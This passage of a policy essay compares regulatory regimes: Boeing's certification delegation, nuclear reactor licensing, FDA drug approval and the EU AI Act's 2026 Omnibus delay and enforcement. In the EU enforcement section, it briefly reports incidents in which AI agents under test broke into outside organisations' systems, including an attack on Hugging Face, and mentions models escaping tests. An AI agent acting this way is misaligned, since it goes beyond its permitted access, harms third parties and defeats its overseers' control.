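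In that accident, on 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that damaged rivets could be repaired, and a photograph taken after they closed it shows bolts missing. FAA employees were by then issuing every MAX's certificate, so leniency by Boeing's representatives at the final inspection can't explain the accident. The FAA's inspectors were independent of Boeing, but by the time of that inspection the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

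Earlier inspections could have caught the mistake, but they covered only a small part of the work. The FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than its policy required. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves over 6,800 processes, so 300 audits, each of a different process, would have covered about 4% of them. Inspectors often chose processes they already knew and rarely visited outside the weekday day shift.

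The FAA therefore depended heavily on Boeing to report its own failures. Boeing voluntarily disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance in those three years. The FAA encourages disclosure by waiving penalties for unintentional violations that a company reports promptly and fixes. This is forbearance, but a stricter policy might leave the FAA aware of fewer violations.

After the accident, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing monthly 737 production until quality improved. Particle.news' *FAA Restores Limited Certification Authority to Boeing* gives the limit as 38 a month, which the FAA raised to 42 in October 2025. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). That is little more than 1% of the smallest sum Boeing had risked on its promise to Southwest. The production cap was a more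 serious penalty because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could sell.

### The return of Boeing's authority

FAA officials had started trying to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the panel blew out. One of them said that Boeing's quality had steadily improved, but the inspector general analysed that official's figures and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. The FAA had carried out only three 787 inspections. The managers involved did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when Boeing was ready. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the accident happened.

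The next attempt at delegation was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) announced. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that it and Boeing had made "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July. The FAA still decides whether to approve the designs of new versions.

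The trial resembles the bank supervision in which federal and state examiners took turns, and it is much better evidence than the FAA had in 2023. If Boeing's representatives had been more lenient than the FAA's inspectors, they should have found fewer problems in their weeks. But they knew the FAA was comparing the two groups, and they may behave differently without the comparison. Both groups could also miss the same hidden defects. In its announcement, the FAA gave no figures and did not say what result would have led it to refuse.

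The FAA mainly argues that returning the authority lets its inspectors spend more time watching aircraft during assembly. The missing bolts support this argument, since an inspector could have noticed they were missing before workers installed the cabin wall, but not after assembly was finished. The change will look justified if the FAA does move those inspectors to the assembly line and Boeing's quality holds up as production rises, but mistaken if the FAA later cuts the freed hours. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025, so it will have to decide in 2028 whether to renew it.

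## Licensing of nuclear reactors and approval of new drugs

American law forbids anyone to run a commercial reactor or sell a new drug without permission. Government staff judge the evidence themselves in both regimes, whereas Boeing's own employees do much of the checking behind an airliner's type certificate, which is also a kind of licence. Proposals to license AI often cite the reactor and drug regimes. Critics of both say that delay also causes deaths, because people breathe coal smoke while reactors await approval and patients die waiting for new drugs. In 2025 the president ordered the nuclear regulator to rewrite its rules. The central rule for drugs, that a company must prove its product works, has been law since 1962.

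### The reactor licence before and after Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1956 its chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, before the safety review was complete. The commission then issued the construction permit although its expert advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, but no radiation escaped. Congress split the two roles in 1974 and gave licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

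Under the oldest licensing route, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may demand changes to a plant that is almost finished. A later route combines the two permits but makes it harder for the builder to change the design. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history from a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that the builders of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia needed 180 design changes, each of which had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

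Long waits for reactor permits began before any major accident. In the 1960s the old commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had four times as many cases. This shortage of staff made applicants wait longer, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until the following February, tightened its requirements for operators and stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The first reactor at Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, had taken six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, while the second took 13, from 1974 to 1987. But utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, as construction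 costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so stricter rules can't explain the whole decline.

### The threat to the NRC's budget

By the 1990s, plant operators were complaining that inspectors demanded more than the rules required. In a 1994 study commissioned by several utilities, 41% of surveyed plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The utilities had an interest in that result, but the agency's own inspector general also found that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on what mattered for safety. Meanwhile, Congress's audit office accused the NRC of tolerating declining performance at some plants. Both criticisms could be true if inspectors were strict about paperwork while letting serious problems continue.

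In June 1998 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power, proposed cutting the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The cut would have eliminated the jobs of more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, including over 500 who oversaw nuclear plants, according to an NRC statement (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). The subcommittee had compared the NRC's resources with those of the French and Japanese regulators. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, replied that France had one national utility and three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

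Accounts differ on the size of the threatened cut. Longstreth and colleagues describe a cut of one-third, while Mother Jones' *senator strangelove* (1999) puts it at $90 million, about 18% of the budget the president had requested. The two chambers passed bills that cut only about 4% from the request. In a letter published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998), Jackson told Domenici that the agency would nevertheless reduce its reactor inspections and lose about 170 staff by the end of fiscal 2000. She called the bills a "catalyst" for a revised approach to regulation.

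The NRC introduced that approach, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000 after trials at eight reactors. Under it, the agency grades each problem by its importance to safety and responds accordingly. The NRC had been moving in this direction since at least 1995, so Domenici's threat probably sped up the reform more than it caused it.

The industry praised the new system, and so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC. Reactors had become far more reliable, running at over 90% of capacity compared with just over 60% in the 1980s, but most of that improvement came under the older, more burdensome system, since they had begun to reach that level by 2000. Operators may still have been right that the old system wasted effort, because a plant can become more reliable despite its paperwork.

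### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors found large cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check theirs by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A thorough check required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March.

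NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the original date, then compromised on mid-February. After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the lid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was not designed to take that pressure and was already bulging. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

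GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant and had borrowed guidance meant for licence amendments. The NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the NRC's inspector general said that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy.

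Richard Meserve, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the inspector general's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" in the agency's published rebuttal (NRC, 2003). He argued that FirstEnergy's agreement to shut down in February had made the order unnecessary. The agency also said that the cracks were of the size and type its staff had predicted and that none posed an immediate danger.

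Meserve had a point about the cracks, but the staff did not know about the hole in the reactor lid. It had probably been growing for several years, and the failure to recognise the corrosion in that time mattered much more than the six or seven extra weeks of operation. The resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and in clogged air monitors but had not realised what it meant. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions.

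The corrosion probably began before the 2000 inspection reform, so the reform can't explain why inspectors missed the corrosion when it started. But GAO concluded that the new process was not good at detecting early signs of decline either. It recommended that the NRC look for such signs in how companies ran their plants. The NRC refused because it thought this would amount to managing the plants itself.

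### Executive Order 14300

In the following years Congress became friendlier to nuclear power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, Congress told the NRC not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. The NRC rewrote its mission statement to include "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. This moved the NRC somewhat closer to the old commission's double role, though Congress did not ask it to promote particular projects.

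President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and fee caps would enforce these deadlines by preventing it from billing for a review that ran over. The order also called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing and gave the agency until late November 2026 to finish a "wholesale revision" of its rules.

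The order cited AI among the energy-intensive industries that new reactors could supply. A companion order let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land for military facilities and AI data centres, without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Data centre developers also want more power from existing plants. The demand for electricity acted like an economic shock, but it made new reactors more valuable rather than making the old rules too expensive to follow.

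The order mainly argued that the NRC's efforts to protect Americans from remote risks had done more harm than good. It noted that only two reactors authorised by the agency since 1978 had entered commercial service. That count is weak evidence against the NRC, because it also depends on how many reactors companies want to build. By 2010 utilities had applied for 28 new reactors, and the NRC had hired about a third more staff to handle the work. Utilities dropped most of those projects when shale gas made electricity cheap, the recession reduced demand, and the Fukushima accident in Japan renewed public fears.

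The order's point that other energy sources also cause harm is better supported. Coal kills far more people through air pollution than nuclear power does through accidents and radiation. If strict licensing keeps a coal plant open for ten more years, the resulting deaths are among the harms of that licensing, although no NRC inspector will have to account for them. The licensing does much less harm if gas or wind would have replaced the coal anyway.

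### The dispute over low doses of radiation

The order also criticized the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is completely safe. Besides setting fixed dose limits, the NRC requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

Suppose 1,000 units of radiation give a person an extra 5% chance of a fatal cancer. Under the model, one unit adds 0.005%. If 1,000 workers each receive one unit a year, the model predicts 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years. A shield that halves their exposure would prevent one death every 40 years. If the shield costs $10 million a year, each life saved costs $400 million, and the same money would save many more people elsewhere.

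A regulator can accept the model and still decide that the shield isn't "reasonable", so the example doesn't show that the model is wrong. The dispute over cost is therefore partly about how inspectors interpret "reasonable". In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model. It conceded that any extra disease at very low doses was generally impossible to detect, but still considered the model a sound basis for regulation. In 2025 scientists at the government's Idaho National Laboratory recommended that the agency reconsider the model and stop applying ALARA to doses below a new, higher limit for workers.

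In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model but replace ALARA with graded steps for managing doses below the legal limits. The Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) described ALARA as a foundational principle in place for 50 years. Senator Patty Murray requested a comment period of more than 45 days, but Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, refused, telling her that 45 days was "sufficient" (Nieh, 2026). In late August the agency was still preparing to drop the standard, according to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

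The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wants to keep ALARA for existing plants and remove it only for new ones. Owners of existing plants have already adapted to it and may value public confidence more than the savings from dropping it. A start-up that has not yet designed its shielding has more to gain from removing ALARA.

### What the NRC had finished by late 2026

The NRC had completed several parts of the revision by the order's deadline. In March 2026 it adopted a third licensing route, for advanced reactors, which Congress had requested in a 2019 law. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final version dropped the draft's ALARA requirement. In October the NRC let applicants reuse data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had tested. The agency says it will still review each application independently and that the rule does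 not change its safety requirements.

Another rule sets time limits for hearings in which members of the public challenge an application, from six months for the simplest cases to 18 for the most complicated, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC dropped plans to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations and to make challengers argue their full case before the agency had agreed to hear it. The rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

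On 17 November the NRC published a rule to narrow the work of its expert safety committee, whose warning about Fermi 1 the old commission had ignored. The committee would still review new designs, but it would no longer review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it attracts serious objections. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the estimated saving as less than $400,000 a year. A saving this small would not justify much extra risk, though reviewing unfamiliar reactors may be a better use of the experts' time.

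The loss of staff could matter more than any of these rules. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House proposed to cut nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The president had also fired a commissioner and put the NRC's rules under White House review, which makes it harder for the agency to refuse a project the White House wants.

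The NRC can review some designs quickly. It finished its technical review of the construction permit application for TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But the same staff may soon face many applications at once, each with a fixed deadline.

### Proof that a drug works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938. At first, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within a set period. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety data were inadequate. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

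Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. A company now needs the FDA's explicit approval and must provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works. The effectiveness requirement went well beyond the problem with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but was unsafe. The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

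Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without clearly improving their quality. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to scientific difficulties and to a decline that began before the law. The law survived Peltzman's criticism and the deregulation of the 1980s.

Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that it survived because the FDA's power rests less on legal authority than on its reputation among doctors, scientists, judges, politicians and drug companies. Kelsey's refusal gave the agency a lasting image as a protector of the public. A company that attacked the FDA risked looking like the makers of thalidomide, and politicians gained little by weakening an agency that voters trusted.

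Reputation also gives the agency a reason to be too cautious. The victims of a dangerous drug and the FDA officials who approved it are easy to identify, but patients may die waiting for a good drug without anyone connecting their deaths to the delay. Carpenter's theory explains why a strict rule lasted, but it doesn't establish whether the rule was appropriately strict.

### AIDS and accelerated approval

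The AIDS epidemic drew public attention to the people harmed by slow drug approval. In October 1988, activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Many of them were dying of AIDS, so it was hard to dismiss them as a front for the drug industry.

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. A company can get approval by showing that its drug improves a measure likely to predict a real benefit, such as the number of immune cells in a patient's blood. It must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better. Some AIDS activists came to worry that drugs were reaching the market without enough evidence for patients to know which ones to take.

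Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish a trial that might end those sales. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A large trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA was unable to remove it from the market until 2023. By then Congress had made withdrawals quicker and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

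### User fees and review deadlines

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies pay a fee with each application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to finishing most reviews by a deadline. The standard target was 12 months at first and later ten, with six for drugs that promise a major advance. After the act, reviews that had often taken two years or more usually took about one.

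Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. Approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning label, compared with drugs approved at other times.

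If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 5% of the last-minute ones were. But the estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, which in this example would mean a withdrawal rate between just over 1% and about 22%.

FDA officials disputed the data. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer analysis in 2012, and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous, which would produce some of the same pattern without any rushing. Even if the deadlines caused some safety problems, patients gained from getting good drugs a year sooner, and the study did not weigh that benefit against the harm.

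The NRC's new 18-month limit could create the same pressure, but its effects would be much harder to detect. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, and many of their faults soon show up because millions of patients take them. The NRC will approve far fewer reactors, and a hidden weakness in one might not show for decades. Longstreth and colleagues also warn that agencies without enough staff tend to meet short deadlines by delaying the official start of a review.

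### The drug rules in 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said it would spare drug reviewers. That June the FDA introduced a voucher program, promising recipients a decision within one or two months. Senior officials choose the recipients using broad criteria such as national health priorities, which gives companies a reason to court those officials.

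A change announced in February 2026 comes closer to the core of the 1962 law. The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, but its commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its vaccines and biologics centre, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the default.

Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. If companies tested 400 useless drugs, about ten would pass a single trial and probably none would pass two. The FDA would probably catch some of the ten by reviewing the supporting evidence, and it can also ask for a stronger result from the single trial.

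The new default is closer to past practice than these odds suggest. Since 1997, Congress has allowed approval based on one trial with supporting evidence. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) found that 37% of the uses approved from 2005 to 2012 rested on a single main trial. Makary and Prasad argued that modern trials are better and that a second one takes time and money. Their argument will look sound if drugs approved on one trial hold up in later studies as well as older drugs did.

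### Why the drug rule lasted longer

The president could attack the NRC partly because it had approved so few reactors. The FDA approves about 50 novel drugs in a typical year, so nobody can plausibly say it has stopped the industry. Companies also value FDA approval because doctors and insurers rely on it to decide what to prescribe and pay for. A reactor licence does not let its owner charge more for electricity, so the owner sees it mostly as a cost.

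The FDA made exceptions early, when AIDS patients demanded them, which reduced the pressure for repeal. The NRC was slower to adapt its rules to new kinds of reactor. It had also annoyed both operators and safety campaigners, which left it with few committed defenders when demand for electricity jumped.

The NRC and the FDA both still have to apply the legal tests for approval. An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC must still find that a reactor will protect public health and safety before it issues a licence. Companies must still prove to the FDA that a drug works, as they have since 1962, but the proof it asks for is now easier to supply. The president needed a public order partly because the NRC was set up as an independent agency. The FDA is part of the health department, and its leaders could change what counts as enough evidence by announcing a new policy.

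The law that lets the FDA collect user fees expires in September 2027. Congress has to renew it to keep many of the agency's reviewers in their jobs, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the review deadlines with the drug industry.

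## The delay of the EU AI Act

American officials applied the reactor and drug rules for decades before loosening them, but the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to take effect. The delay helps companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. It left the duties of frontier AI developers almost unchanged, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

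### Duties for uses and duties for models

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Some of them depend on what an AI system is used for. The Act bans a few practices outright and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include uses in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

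The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must control the quality of its data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, it must also show that the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone uses, the provider assesses this itself. Like a licence, this process requires a check before the sale, but usually no public authority has to give permission.

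European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" that turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the Act. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Until a standard prescribes tests for this, a company that sells CV-screening software has to guess what an authority will later accept.

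Other duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents, regardless of how people use them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the basic duties are to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, so it can keep the threshold up to date.

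A voluntary code of practice sets out how model providers can comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but Meta has not. The Act's duties still apply to Meta.

### What the 2026 law changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

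| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

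The postponement will still affect the market after the duties for high-risk systems begin. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. If companies launch ten new types a month, a 16-month delay exempts another 160 types. Many AI systems change often, so the exemption may be short in practice, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

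The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Lawmakers extended some concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones and narrowed the definition of a safety component. They also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

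In other places lawmakers were stricter than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to let companies skip registering systems they had themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers kept a simpler form of registration. They also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include this ban. Two months later, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that people had made with its Grok tool, and the scandal probably made the ban easier to pass.

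For frontier AI developers, the Omnibus mostly strengthened oversight. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. It can inspect premises and appoint outside auditors to help it monitor those systems. But the Omnibus also weakened oversight in one way, by removing the Commission's power to give the code of practice general validity throughout the EU. Lawmakers thought this power unnecessary because the code has limited legal effect. The loss looks minor, but the Commission can no longer use this power to extend the code to a company that refuses to sign.

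### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The Omnibus attributes the new dates to delays in the standards and in the national authorities that were supposed to apply the Act. The European Commission's proposal for the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gave the same reasons in its explanatory memorandum. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), still described both delays in March 2026, five months before the original date.

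The best evidence that these problems were real comes from the TIC Council, which represents the companies that assess compliance with the Act. These companies had an interest in an early start because they will earn fees once the duties apply. The council's head told Euronews that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Without those authorities, the assessment companies could not get official status, and "the system cannot fully function".

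The shortage of assessors affected only part of the market, though. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. Hiring software doesn't, so the missing standards were a much better reason to delay the rules for its makers.

Governments were also partly responsible for the problem they were solving. The member states that had failed to name authorities had votes in the Council, which approved the postponement. The Omnibus also gave member states an extra year for another overdue task, setting up supervised environments where companies can test AI systems. Industry may share some of the blame for the late standards, because companies' experts do much of the work in standards bodies, but this is not evidence that companies deliberately delayed them.

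Outside pressure was growing from three sources at the same time. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had argued in a 2024 report to the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI in a speech in Paris. In July more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

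The Commission's memorandum doesn't mention Draghi, Washington or the companies' letter. It does open with the Commission's commitment to make Europe more competitive and lighten the burden of regulation, which was Draghi's main theme. It is therefore easy to believe that he influenced the general policy, but the memorandum doesn't show how much he influenced the new dates.

Industry had access to the Commission. The memorandum reports "a large number of bilateral meetings" with interested parties in 2025, without naming them. It also counts 718 replies to three consultations in the spring, 513 to a later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of smaller businesses. These exercises covered a wider set of digital laws, so the totals are weak evidence of support for delaying the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the trade association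 had led industry's calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The Commission adopted much of what such groups wanted, but it also had its own reasons for doing so.

The case that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. The largest American developers would have gained most from relief from the duties on general-purpose models, but the dates for those duties did not change. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to simplify its digital rules in general. President Trump's threat that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google cannot have been a cause, because it came in July 2026, after the Council's final vote on the Omnibus in June.

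### Retreat or repair

The law firm Lewis Silkin called the proposal "calibration, not capitulation" in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The firm argued that serious enforcement would not have started in August 2026 anyway, because authorities still had to hire staff and investigations take years. This partly undermines the case for delay, since companies had less to fear from the original date if authorities were not ready to enforce it. But a careful company would still have spent money to meet requirements that a later standard might contradict.

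The order of events fits both readings. The Commission refused a pause in July 2025 and proposed one in November. In between, member states missed their August deadline, which gave the Commission a new reason to change its mind. Political pressure had also grown, since Draghi called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules.

The choice of which duties to postpone suggests that lawmakers were repairing the Act rather than retreating from it in general. They delayed the high-risk duties, for which companies had no standards, and kept the dates for model providers, who already had a code of practice. In a general retreat, they would more likely have postponed the Commission's enforcement powers as well, and would hardly have added new bans.

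The looser rules on staff training and the concessions to mid-sized companies are harder to explain as fixes to the timetable, because no missing standard prevented companies from training their staff. Lawmakers said the old training duty was a burden, especially for smaller businesses. They may be right, but that is a judgement about whether the duty was worthwhile. The Omnibus therefore seems both to fix the Act's dates and to reflect some loss of confidence in its less important duties.

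The Commission did not assess the effects of the delay very carefully. It estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but it published no full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real policy options to compare. It could have compared delays of different lengths. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay the same. This overlooks people whom a biased hiring system rejects in 2027, before the system's maker has to meet those requirements.

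Under the original proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than a final deadline. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would not know when the rules would start. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready early.

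The Act could be delayed again if companies and governments are not ready in December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, only three months before that duty begins for stand-alone systems. If the guidance is late, companies will have a good argument for another postponement. The United States repeatedly postponed internal-control audits for smaller companies and then permanently exempted them, and Colorado delayed its AI law and then replaced it. DIGITALEUROPE already wants lawmakers to use the pause to reconsider whether the Act works at all.

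### Enforcement against model providers

The AI Office used its new powers within a month to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered models' safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office.

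Such requests are an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the office can itself evaluate a model and order corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In the best-known case, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report may have influenced them even though the Commission could not yet fine them, but they also had reason to want good relations with their future regulator.

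In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview with the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the news report *KI-Angriffe*. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the rules do not cover testing itself but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The official is reinterpreting the Act more strictly, and a court may reject that reading. If it does, the Act will miss some of the dangers that led Anderljung and colleagues to propose licences for developing models as well as for releasing them.

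*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Campaigners and researchers were urging EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties rely largely on what developers say about themselves.

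Independent checks need staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission estimated that the office's wider role under its proposal would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The Omnibus says the Commission "should" give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement (until February 2027 at the latest) would probably set the tone for years.

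## Rules for frontier AI developers in the United States

The United States had imposed few duties on frontier AI developers that could be removed, while the EU kept nearly all of theirs when it revised its AI Act. No American law has ever required a licence to train or release a model, and the main federal duty on the largest developers lasted less than 15 months. Much of the loosening before mid-2026 therefore affected bills and voluntary arrangements rather than rules in force. In summer 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and California began to plan rules stricter than a bill its governor had vetoed two years earlier.

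### The federal reporting duty, 2023–2025

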